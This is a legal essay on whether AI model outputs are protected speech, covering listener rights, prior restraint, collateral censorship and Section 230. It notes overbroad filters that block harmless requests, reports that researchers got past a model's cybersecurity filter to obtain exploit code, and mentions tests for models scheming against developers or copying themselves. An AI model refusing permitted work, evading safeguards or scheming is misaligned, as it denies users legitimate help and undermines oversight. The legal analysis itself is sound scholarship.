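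Salib argues that a model's output is not the user's speech by comparing the user to someone who requests a poem. Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's haiku mentions cream. If the dish contains no cream, the mistake is Betty's rather than Amber's, so the haiku must be Betty's speech. A user is in Amber's position because they learn what the output says by reading it. A more detailed prompt narrows the possible outputs but still does not determine the exact wording.

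Salib accepts that Amber can make the haiku her own speech by chanting it in the street. He would let the government regulate what the model produces, but not what a user does with it. He compares this to punishing an official who leaks secrets, which is lawful even though it deprives a newspaper of stories it would have had the right to print.

That distinction works well for a weapon formula, which few people want to publish as their own opinion, but badly for satire. A writer drafting with a model repeatedly keeps some lines and rejects others, and a law that stops the model from producing jokes about the president interferes with the writing at every step. Salib partly answers this objection by treating some outputs, such as those used for proofreading and brainstorming, as tools for speech. Laws that burden such tools usually face *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the government must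 show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. The law must also be reasonably tailored to that interest and leave people other ways to communicate.

Sunstein's imaginary law would fail that test too, because its purpose is to suppress criticism. So the two scholars could disagree about whose speech the satire is and still agree that the government may not ban it. Their disagreement matters more for a ban on weapon instructions, which could survive intermediate scrutiny much more easily than strict scrutiny.

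### Speech without intention

Salib thinks outputs may be speech, but not the speech of anyone with rights. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that outputs are not speech at all, because speech requires someone who intends to communicate, and a model predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and intends nothing. They conclude that if there is no speech, nobody can have a right to hear it, so users have at most a weak claim to receive what a model produces. They limit the argument to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

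Atkinson and colleagues also argue that court rulings protecting source code do not extend to what a model writes, though some defenders of AI speech might rely on them. Around 2000, American courts held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Atkinson and colleagues reply that models are not made of code.

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Daniel Lyons (2026) objects that courts have never required a human author. They protect anonymous speech, corporate speech and dull facts such as the price of a prescription drug. He argues that protection depends on whether the words communicate something. Atkinson and colleagues fairly answer that no binding American decision protects anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. Even an anonymous pamphlet has an author. But until recently courts had almost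 no occasion to consider fluent text without a human author, so the lack of precedent does not help either side much.

TLPC, a clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief for Garcia that drew an analogy to copyright, which does not protect works without a human author. The analogy is weak because copyright gives authors control over their work, while the First Amendment limits what government may do. For example, the government may not ban Shakespeare's plays, even though nobody holds a copyright in them.

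Salib himself doubts the premise about intention. He notes that models form generalizations and apply them to problems they have not seen, and that nobody knows enough about consciousness to say what models lack. He thinks courts can leave the question open, because a reader can learn from an answer or argue with it whether or not anything intended it.

### The listener

The argument Barthold puts first rests on the listener's right. Barthold told the September panel that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and was never American. On this view, a model's answers are information, so a law that bans them violates the rights of the people who want to read them. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also give more weight to users' rights, as readers and as speakers, than to those of developers.

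One might object that this right covers only existing information, and that a law can stop a model from answering without taking anything from readers. Barthold's response relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a Los Angeles law that made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even one they had never read. The Supreme Court reasoned that sellers would stock fewer books of every kind, which would burden the public. *Smith* shows that restricting a supplier can restrict readers. But the bookseller had his own rights, and his books had human authors, so the case does not establish what readers can claim when no one else involved has rights.

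Sunstein looks for support for listeners' rights in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court recognized that the professors had an interest in hearing him. It still ruled against them because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Sunstein emphasizes that the Court recognized the listeners' rights, and he attributes the result to the government's special power over its borders.

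Salib draws the opposite lesson, that a listener's right is weak when it stands alone. He points to *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a foreign-born union organizer and lost. But the organizer lived in the United States and had speech rights himself. Salib's other example is *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners. The prisoners had no right to such interviews, and the Court upheld a ban on them without requiring a compelling reason.

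Whether a ban on AI outputs would survive may depend on which of them is right. Salib's evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges tend to defer to the government at borders and in prisons for reasons unrelated to listeners. *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, suggests a stronger right, since the addressees won on their own rights alone. But that law made addressees ask for their mail, whereas a ban on outputs would apply to the company. It is fairly clear from the cases that the listener's right exists, but much less clear how strong it is.

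Sunstein also tests his position on the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that answers questions with stock phrases such as "Most likely". His reasoning implies that a legislature could not require the toy to approve of everything the president does. If it could, the government could dictate what any talking device says whenever no person is speaking.

### What each answer means when a model refuses

Suppose a model refuses to tell a nursing student how botulinum toxin works. If outputs are nobody's speech and readers have no right to them, a state could order this refusal with little constitutional resistance. A company that chose to refuse would be withholding a service, not silencing anyone. But the company would also lose its best defense against a state order that the model answer or say particular things.

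If the answer would have been the developer's speech, a state ban on it would normally face strict scrutiny. The developer's own refusal to give it would be a decision not to speak. It would be odd to call that censorship, just as it would be odd to say that a columnist who avoids a subject is censoring readers.

A restriction on AI output most resembles censorship when the speech is the user's. A user who asks a model to sharpen a satire they have drafted is what the legal scholar Felix Wu calls an *original speaker*, the party with a speaker's own stake in the message. The developer is a *speech intermediary*, a business that helps produce other people's speech, and its refusal interferes with the user's expression. The user still has no First Amendment claim against the developer.

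The student hasn't drafted anything and only wants information, so the student has a claim as a listener. The student could raise that claim against a law or regulator that forced the company to withhold the explanation, but not against a company that freely chose to withhold it.

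## Prior restraint

A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing scheme that stops speech before anyone hears it, whereas an ordinary law punishes speakers afterwards. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints. England licensed printing until 1695. The licenses covered presses and printers as well as individual works, according to *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a legal summary from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). The American idea of a free press grew largely out of opposition to that system.

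A filter on an AI model also blocks output in advance, without a judge and often without a stated reason. In 2026 SpeechMap, a project that tests what AI models refuse to say, accused Anthropic and the US government of creating an "algorithmic prior restraint". Whether that name fits depends mostly on how much of the decision the government made.

### A newspaper, a secret history and a film

In 1927 a Minneapolis weekly, *The Saturday Press*, published nine issues accusing the police chief and other officials of going easy on gangsters. The articles were also antisemitic. A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently forbade the publishers to produce such a paper under any name. If they disobeyed, they could go to jail for up to a year.

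The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that officials could still use the libel laws against the paper. But under this law a publisher had to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and well meant, or lose the right to print. Hughes called this requirement "the essence of censorship". He allowed exceptions for such things as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence. CECC notes that the dissenters denied that an injunction was a prior restraint, because no official had to approve the paper before it came out.

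Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Court refused, 6–3, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a three-paragraph joint opinion, it said little more than that the government had not met its "heavy burden".

The justices gave their reasons separately. William Brennan objected that the government had shown only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a phrase that lawyers now often treat as the test. Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers, partly because Congress had passed no law authorizing such an injunction. He added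 that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers. Most of the justices thus left room for some restraints, and in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

Film censorship lasted longer. Maryland required approval from a state board before anyone could show a film other than a newsreel, and the board could reject films that tended to "debase or corrupt morals". Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it. The state convicted him, even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film.

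The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It allowed film boards to continue but required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and any ban before the court rules may only preserve the status quo. The court must then decide promptly. Maryland's system had none of these safeguards. In the one reported case with known dates, the first ruling took four months and the exhibitor's final victory took six. Two justices would have banned film censors altogether.

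### Why advance suppression is treated as worse

A licensing system, such as one that requires approval before a film can open, is likely to suppress more than prosecution afterwards. The law professor Thomas Emerson explained why in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). A licensing board examines everything, including harmless work that no prosecutor would ever have noticed. It can ban a work simply by refusing approval, while a prosecutor has to spend months on a trial and persuade a jury. The board also works with little publicity. Since "the function of the censor is to censor", its staff have a professional interest in finding things to ban.

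Maryland's record fits this account. In *Freedman*, Brennan cited Emerson and noted that the state's highest court had reversed the film board in every reported case. That record is striking, even though there were only three such cases and exhibitors with weak arguments may not have appealed.

Emerson also considered an argument for licensing, which some publishers preferred because it let them know in advance what they could legally publish. He thought the public would lose under licensing, because bolder speakers could no longer publish first and risk punishment. He also admitted that a government that punished speech harshly enough could do more damage than a censor.

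Most of Emerson's reasons apply much less to judges than to boards. An injunction comes from a court, usually after a hearing, and binds particular people. Vincent Blasi tried to explain in "Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint" (1981) why the law should still distrust both systems. He argued that both require someone to judge speech in the abstract, before anyone can see its effect. He also argued that officials are likely to overuse both, and that both treat speaking as a hazardous activity that requires prior clearance.

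"Rethinking Prior Restraint" (1983), by John Jeffries, accepts the case against administrative licensing but finds little reason to treat injunctions as worse than criminal laws. A vague criminal statute can deter thousands of people from speaking, while an injunction restrains only one speaker. Jeffries judges a rule by how much speech it deters, and whether the government acts before or after someone speaks is a poor guide to that. The usual reply is that a person who breaks a criminal law can argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, while a person who disobeys an injunction generally cannot. But courts could change that rule without keeping the whole prior restraint doctrine.

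Marin Scordato (1989) argued that the standard definition of prior restraint defies common sense and that the reasons for singling it out are incoherent. A threat of prison also works by stopping people before they speak.

Jeffries did think that timing matters for state secrets, because nearly all the harm comes from the first publication. The same is true of instructions for a weapon. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, prosecuting someone afterwards does not make the explanation secret again. This is a good reason for wanting to act early, but it does not show that a board would do so only when it should.

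### A filter compared with a licensing board

The table compares Maryland's old film board with a filter that an AI developer adopts by its own choice.

| Feature | Film board | Developer's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every film except newsreels | Potentially every request and answer |
| Timing | Before the first showing | Before the user sees an answer |
| Decision-maker | State officials | Company staff, who set rules that software applies |
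| Speed | No deadline | Almost immediate |
| Notice | The exhibitor learned of a rejection at once | Varies, and often comes without a reason |
| Review | A second look by the board, then the courts | Whatever the company offers |
| Effect of a refusal | Nobody could lawfully show the film in Maryland | The user can lawfully look elsewhere |

The filter can cover more material than Maryland's board could, because the censors had to watch each film, while software can check millions of conversations a day. The filter's speed removes one of the main complaints in *Freedman*, that a film could lose its audience while its owner waited for a court. But that speed also means that no person considers the individual case.

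Unlike a film censor, who gained nothing by approving a film, an AI company sells answers and may lose a customer each time it refuses unnecessarily. This incentive should make the company more careful than a censor about what it blocks, but it does not always do so. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filter to catch some requests that it knew were probably harmless.

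Before chatbots became popular, Jack Balkin spoke of "digital prior restraint" at a 2014 Harvard Law Review event, according to Rebecca Tushnet's notes, *HLR Free Speech Symposium*. He said that online filters are hard to see and deliberately too broad, and that they leave it to the speaker to do something about a block. His examples included filters that governments run themselves and those they induce private companies to run.

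Both kinds of example involve a government, but the developer's own filter does not. Judge James Oakes, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers*, defined a prior restraint as an official restriction, whichever branch of government imposes it. If Anthropic decides by itself to block questions about toxins, the block may be overbroad, secretive and annoying, but no official has imposed it. Emerson knew in 1955 that film studios and comic-book publishers ran similar private censorship codes, and he did not count them among his types of prior restraint.

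A private company can, however, carry out a restraint that the government imposed. Another speaker at the symposium, Dawn Nunziato, described a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block sites that the attorney general identified as child pornography. Some providers preferred an informal notice to a court order. Although the Constitution does not protect child pornography, a federal court found a prior restraint in 2004 because the law did not require anyone to notify the owners of the blocked sites or give them a hearing. Whether an AI filter is a prior restraint therefore depends on whether the government did anything comparable.

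### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

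The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity filter. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, blocking Fable did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

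Anthropic then worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out terms in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

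SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that this episode turned the filter from a product decision into "de facto regulation". In early June, Anthropic could still reverse the filter, but by July it had learned what happens when officials find a safeguard inadequate. SpeechMap's tests of the restored model found changes in only a small fraction of prompts, but the paper says such tests cannot detect the more important change, in who controls the limit.

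SpeechMap campaigns for companies to disclose what their models refuse, and the essay ends with a request for donations. The author also drafted the essay with Claude, probably Fable 5 itself. Anthropic has an interest too, because it was describing a settlement with a department that could shut its models off again.

The two accounts differ on what users are told. SpeechMap says that users learned "almost nothing" and that people using the consumer app see a vague pop-up. Anthropic says that it notifies users when Fable blocks a request and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Both accounts can be true, because a programmer can learn from a notice that Fable did not answer without learning why, or whether a government wanted the limit. SpeechMap concedes that users can see when a request is refused and that the interface for software developers discloses refusals well. Anthropic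 also announced on its blog that it had built the new classifier with the government, but a user who saw the pop-up probably would not know that.

They also disagree about how large a role the government played in setting the limit. According to SpeechMap, the government reviewed and approved the filter's thresholds in private negotiations. Anthropic says only that it worked closely with the government on the classifier and that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". SpeechMap quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but approving a model is different from choosing which questions it will answer. Neither account identifies a threshold that an official chose, and none of the terms that Sobhan reports includes one.

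SpeechMap's best argument is about the filters that nobody discussed. The government may never have asked for anything on biology, it may have seen no need to ask because the existing filter was already strict enough, or it may have asked and Anthropic had nothing to change. An outsider can't tell which of these happened. Anthropic's decision in August to narrow the biology filter suggests that the company could still change this limit, at least, but we can't tell from that decision whether it felt it needed permission.

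SpeechMap directs most of its criticism at the filter, but the suspension is a better candidate for a prior restraint. An official order made a public model unavailable for nineteen days. No judge approved the order beforehand, and SpeechMap found no published standard behind it. The company also seems to have been unwilling to withdraw the model, Fable, voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted calls to do so.

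The closest precedent is an encryption case described in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and a federal judge held that the licensing rule was a prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed about *source code*, which programmers read, but did not extend the ruling to *object code*, which only machines read. The full court then withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are more like object code. On that view, an export control on a model restricts a machine. But people use this machine mainly to get sentences, so the comparison to object code fits a model less well than it would fit a compiler.

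SpeechMap is too pessimistic when it argues that free-speech law offers nothing here because nobody was targeting speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks more or less as he liked. The newspaper did not have to prove that he had misused the power, because unlimited discretion over speech was dangerous in itself. The Court confined this reasoning to permits closely connected to expression and said that building permits would rarely qualify. A challenge to the Fable order would therefore have depended on whether a judge thought a language model was more like a newspaper rack or a building. No court decided that question because the dispute ended in negotiation.

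The restored filter is harder to challenge than the suspension because Anthropic designed it. The company says it will keep refining the filter to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's choice is not entirely free, since the government can bring back the controls, but pressuring a company raises different legal questions from ordering it to stop.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for an order. SpeechMap reports that OpenAI shared the list of partners with the government, which approved it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Sobhan reports that the company delayed the full public launch.

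A list of approved users resembles the English system more than a filter does, since the English licenses also determined who could use a press. It also resembles *Lamont*, in which readers had to ask the Post Office for communist mail, because in both cases the government could learn who wanted the material. The government only asked OpenAI for this arrangement, but the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that a request can still be a prior restraint if it works in practice like an order. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best model for two weeks, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

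An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary procedure, under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. SpeechMap quotes a former White House adviser who called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. SpeechMap wants the government to publish every demand it makes of a developer. Anthropic said that rules for releasing models should be "codified in strong regulation" and should apply equally to all leading developers.

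### What a licensing law would need

A statute could set out the requirements that developers had to guess in June. But it would make the government's role plain, and so make a legal challenge more likely than it tends to be with informal pressure.

Mark and Scher consider two kinds of statute. The first would classify dangerous AI research as secret. They regard this as a classic prior restraint, which would have to meet Stewart's demanding test of direct and immediate damage. The second would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug. They think courts would accept the second if it had clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge and a requirement that the government justify any denial. The paper calls both policies sound. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced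 AI.

A clear standard might deny a license to any model that, in a specified test, gives a novice substantial help in making a listed pathogen. "Alignment" with American interests, the phrase Bove reports Lutnick using about Fable, would not be clear enough, because it is not much more precise than Maryland's "moral and proper".

Deadlines matter at least as much for models as for films. New models appear so often that one delayed for six months might be obsolete by the time it reached the public. The 30 days in the June executive order would be a reasonable starting point. Under *Freedman*, however, the government would have to license the model or go to court before the period ended, and it could not extend the period.

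The burden of proof is a harder problem, and Mark and Scher do not resolve it. They model their proposal on drug regulation, in which the company must show that its product is safe, but *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor. A law could perhaps combine the two by requiring the developer to hand over test results and the government to prove to a judge that those results justify a denial. A developer whose tests were inconclusive would then get its license. Many supporters of licensing would hate that outcome, because their whole aim is to stop models that nobody can show to be safe.

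The Maryland board could watch all of *Revenge at Daybreak*, but no one can read everything that a model might write. A court would have to rely on samples and expert testimony to decide what the model is capable of. An order to withhold the model would then ban a vast amount of harmless writing along with the dangerous part, so it matters whether a stronger filter would work as well.

Even all of *Freedman*'s safeguards might not make a licensing law constitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan pointed out that *Freedman* and similar rulings concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. They gave the government time to find out whether a film was obscene, but did not let it suppress protected speech temporarily and justify it later. If instructions for growing a pathogen are protected speech, a law that denies licenses because of them would probably also have to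 survive strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher think it could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to listed terrorist groups, although the government had not shown that any attack was imminent. The decision supports them on how certain a danger must be. But the ban in *Holder* applied to people who worked with particular groups and left everyone free to speak independently, while a license requirement would affect every user of the model.

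Mark and Scher also suggest a way around most of this. A permit rule that has nothing to do with content, such as one for large events in a city park, does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. They argue that safety tests often look for dangerous conduct by the model, such as scheming against its developers, and are therefore not about speech. That seems right for a test of whether a model tries to copy itself onto another computer. Their argument works badly for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, because the examiner has to read the answer to know whether the model failed. They acknowledge that such tests will probably depend on content. A legislature might put the two kinds of test in separate parts of the law, so that one could survive if a court struck down the other.

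### The San Francisco lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, in the Claims Journal, reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. No licensing law does this. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

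As in *Garcia*, the First Amendment applies even though the plaintiffs are private, because a court would issue the order. Calling the dispute one about business practices does not settle the matter either. Minnesota made a similar argument in *Near*, describing the newspaper as a business and the business as a nuisance, but the Supreme Court considered the effect of the law rather than the state's description of it.

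Minnesota wanted to stop a newspaper from repeating its charges against officials, whereas an order to stop training larger models would forbid the companies to build something, regardless of what it might later output. The Supreme Court has defined prior restraints as orders "forbidding certain communications" in advance. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, courts apply prior-restraint analysis only to content-based injunctions. In the Pentagon Papers case, White noted that the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to stop unfair methods of competition, and that such orders often limit what people may say or write.

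Whether an order is a prior restraint would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A limit on the computing power used for training would probably not be one, though the companies could still argue that it burdened speech more than necessary. A ban on releasing any model that can produce instructions for making nerve gas would be much closer to one, because it would depend on the content of the model's output. An order forbidding the companies' researchers to publish what they had learned about building better models would be a prior restraint of the kind the Court rejected in 1931 and 1971. Judging from the description in the Claims Journal, the plaintiffs are asking mainly for the first kind of order. The companies would have good arguments against it, but prior restraint is unlikely to be the best one.

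## Collateral censorship

The San Francisco plaintiffs want a court to stop AI companies from building something, but most people who sue these companies want money for harm that has already happened. An award of damages is not a prior restraint, but a company that expects to pay damages may block anything that could lead to a lawsuit, including a great deal of lawful speech. *Collateral censorship* is the suppression of other people's lawful speech by an intermediary that fears liability for it. For example, a message board liable for its users' false accusations might delete every post that mentions fraud, removing some malicious rumors but also a true report from an accountant who had seen the books.

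### The bookseller who had not read the book

Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, was sentenced to 30 days in jail in 1956 for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel about a ruthless lesbian businesswoman. He had never read it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's account, *Smith v. California*, but that was no defense under the city's ordinance.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the city compared its ordinance to food laws, which can punish a grocer for selling bad food even if the grocer was careful. The Supreme Court accepted that government may make food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but held that it may not do this to booksellers, because they would then stock only what they had time to inspect. Justice Brennan called the result a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

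The Court did not decide how much a bookseller must know before a state can punish him, whether an honest mistake about obscenity is a defense, or whether a state may sometimes require a bookseller to investigate. Justice Hugo Black, who thought the First Amendment allowed no such laws, warned that legislators could get around the ruling by "merely adding a few new words" about the bookseller's knowledge.

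Smith could have read *Sweeter Than Life*, but an AI developer cannot read most of a model's answers in advance, because they do not exist until a user asks for them. A developer can, however, run software over every answer as the model writes it, so Brennan's point about the limits of human reading applies less to developers. Brennan also argued that a seller who fears punishment becomes timid about anything doubtful, and that applies to software companies as much as to bookshops.

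### Meyerson, Balkin and Kreimer

The law professor Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" in *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995). He observed that a distributor has "no powerful political belief or pride of authorship" to weigh against the cost of a lawsuit, so distributors are easier to deter. He proposed that carriers should be liable only if they took an active part in illegal speech, or if someone had told them that an independent tribunal had found the speech unprotected.

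Jack Balkin describes collateral censorship as the state targeting one party, A, to control the speech of another, B. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, he adds that this raises no special problem when A is a newspaper and B is its reporter, or when A publishes B's book. The law assumes that a publisher has its own reasons to defend what it publishes, but an internet company has no such reasons to defend what any one of its millions of users posts.

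Seth Kreimer's *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) collects examples of collateral censorship, which he calls "proxy censorship". In one, a Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child pornography. Officials targeted about 400 web addresses, but the providers also blocked around 1.2 million innocent sites, since it can be much easier to cut off a group of sites than a single page. Only one provider insisted on a court order, and the state's attorney general responded with a press release that in effect accused it of helping pedophiles.

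Kreimer also describes how one company's caution can spread to others. People who publish through a cautious provider learn to avoid whatever might get them cut off. A business that builds a tutoring app on another company's AI model has the same reason for caution, because it would lose the whole product if it lost access to the model.

### Why an intermediary blocks more than an author would

The threat of liability makes authors more careful too. If caution were the whole problem, the remedy would be to relax the law for everyone, and courts have already relaxed it somewhat. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

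In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011), Felix Wu therefore looks for a harm specific to intermediaries. He finds it where an intermediary suppresses speech that the original speaker would have been willing to publish under the same law.

Collateral censorship happens partly because speakers get rewards that hosts don't share. People write reviews and blogs to build a reputation, to get revenge, to repay a community that has helped them, or because they like to talk. A host may earn advertising money from these posts, but deleting one hardly changes the total. The host also knows less than the speaker. A tenant who complains about a landlord has firsthand knowledge and may have kept the letters, while the host has thousands of posts to judge and little time for each.

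In theory, the tenant could pay the host to take the risk. Wu thinks such deals would rarely work, because bargaining over each post costs too much and a promise to cover the host's losses is worth little if the tenant has no money.

### A worked example

A simple rule captures the argument. A party withholds speech when

p × C > B

where p is the probability of liability, C is what liability would cost, and B is the party's own benefit from publishing. Its break-even probability is therefore B / C. If the risk is any higher, the party stays silent.

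In a hypothetical example, an accusation of fraud against a company carries a 2 percent chance of liability costing 2,000, so the expected cost is 40. The author would gain 100 from publishing the accusation, and a host would gain 1 from carrying it. An AI company would gain 13 from letting its model write the same accusation, mostly because a refusal would annoy a paying customer.

| Party | Benefit | Expected cost | Decision | Break-even probability |
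|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 100 | 40 | Publishes | 5% |
| Host | 1 | 40 | Blocks | 0.05% |
| AI company | 13 | 40 | Blocks | 0.65% |

When the risk of liability is between 0.65 and 5 percent, the author would publish and the AI company would refuse. At a 2 percent risk, about 20 out of 1,000 similar answers would lead to liability, so a company that blocks all 1,000 also blocks about 980 that would not.

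Lawsuits that fail make the difference larger. Suppose each party also has a 5 percent chance of spending 200 on lawyers to defeat a hopeless claim, which adds 10 to its expected cost. The author's break-even probability falls only to 4.5 percent, but the AI company's falls to 0.15 percent. The host would block the accusation even if it were certain to win every case. Kreimer makes the same point about internet providers, for whom dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. He adds that a risk-averse provider may drop a customer even when the expected gain equals the expected loss.

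A more accurate filter blocks fewer harmless answers. If a classifier flagged 100 of the 1,000 answers, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones, the other 900 would carry a risk of about 0.11 percent. That is below even the lower break-even point, so the company would allow them and block 81 harmless answers instead of 980.

The result also depends on how much customers mind being refused. If a refusal cost the AI company more than 40 (or 50, including lawyers' fees), it would answer, just as the author would publish. Competition between models may therefore limit collateral censorship as much as a change in the law would.

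### Section 230 and generated text

The main American protection against collateral censorship online is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Before the internet, defamation law held newspapers liable for everything they printed, including advertisements. Bookshops were liable only for material they knew or had reason to know about, and telephone companies were liable for almost nothing said over their lines.

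Online services did not fit this scheme. As Wu recounts, a court in 1991 treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a bookshop. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, partly because Prodigy used screening software to keep its bulletin boards clean. A service could lower its legal risk by not moderating. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy decision.

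The law bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". It has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and communications privacy. Courts have applied it even when a service knew about a defamatory post and refused to remove it. In *The Future of Free Expression in a Digital Age*, Balkin (2009) ranks it among the most important protections for free expression on the American internet, although the First Amendment does not require it.

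Section 230 may not protect AI companies because it covers only information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a model generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime, its developer seems at least partly responsible for creating that claim. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law does not protect AI that writes poetry or polemics, because it does more than sort other people's content. Cox and Wyden have also said that Section 230 does not cover generative AI.

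AI companies could reply that everything a model knows comes from text that other people wrote, and that a user's prompt determines what it says. The second point has some precedent. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that a dating site was immune after a stranger used its questionnaire to create a false profile of a woman, because the stranger had chosen the answers. But in 2008 the same court denied immunity to Roommates.com, which had required people looking for housing to state their sex and sexual orientation. A user who tells a model to write a lie about a neighbor is much like the stranger on the dating site, but the comparison fails when a user asks an innocent question and the model invents a crime.

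Wu wrote long before ChatGPT, but his reading of Section 230 would weaken AI companies' claim to immunity. He argues that "information" in the statute means a message rather than the facts in it. A blogger who repeats someone else's gossip is therefore a speaker. He also gives the example of Accusearch, a business that sold private telephone records that outside researchers had obtained. It claimed immunity and lost. On this reading, a model's answer is a new message even if every fact in it came from a website. An exact quotation with a link to its source would have a better claim to protection.

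### Whether the developer is placed like an author

Without Section 230, an AI company would have to rely on ordinary defamation law, and it would matter more whether the company behaves like a host or like an author. Wu does not think immunity makes sense for a party that has an original speaker's incentives. He contrasts two people who passed on someone else's e-mail. Ilena Rosenthal posted an e-mail to two newsgroups, where people go to argue with each other. Tom Cremers sent one to a mailing list he moderated. In Wu's view, Rosenthal was speaking for herself even though she didn't write the words, while Cremers was an intermediary because he got credit for running the list and not for any particular message.

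There is a good case that an AI company is more like Rosenthal. Wu says that if a message appears to come from the intermediary, with nothing to suggest otherwise, the law should treat the intermediary as its speaker. ChatGPT's answers appear under OpenAI's brand and have no other author. Customers pay for the answers, not for a place to post. It is also hard to name anyone the company would silence by declining to discuss a radio host's finances.

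The opposing case rests on incentives, which Wu considers the root of the problem. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be generally useful but gains very little from one answer about a radio host. No employee has checked the facts in that answer or wants to publicize them. The model also writes an enormous number of answers, each within seconds or minutes. In these respects, OpenAI resembles Cremers and his mailing list, but on a much larger scale.

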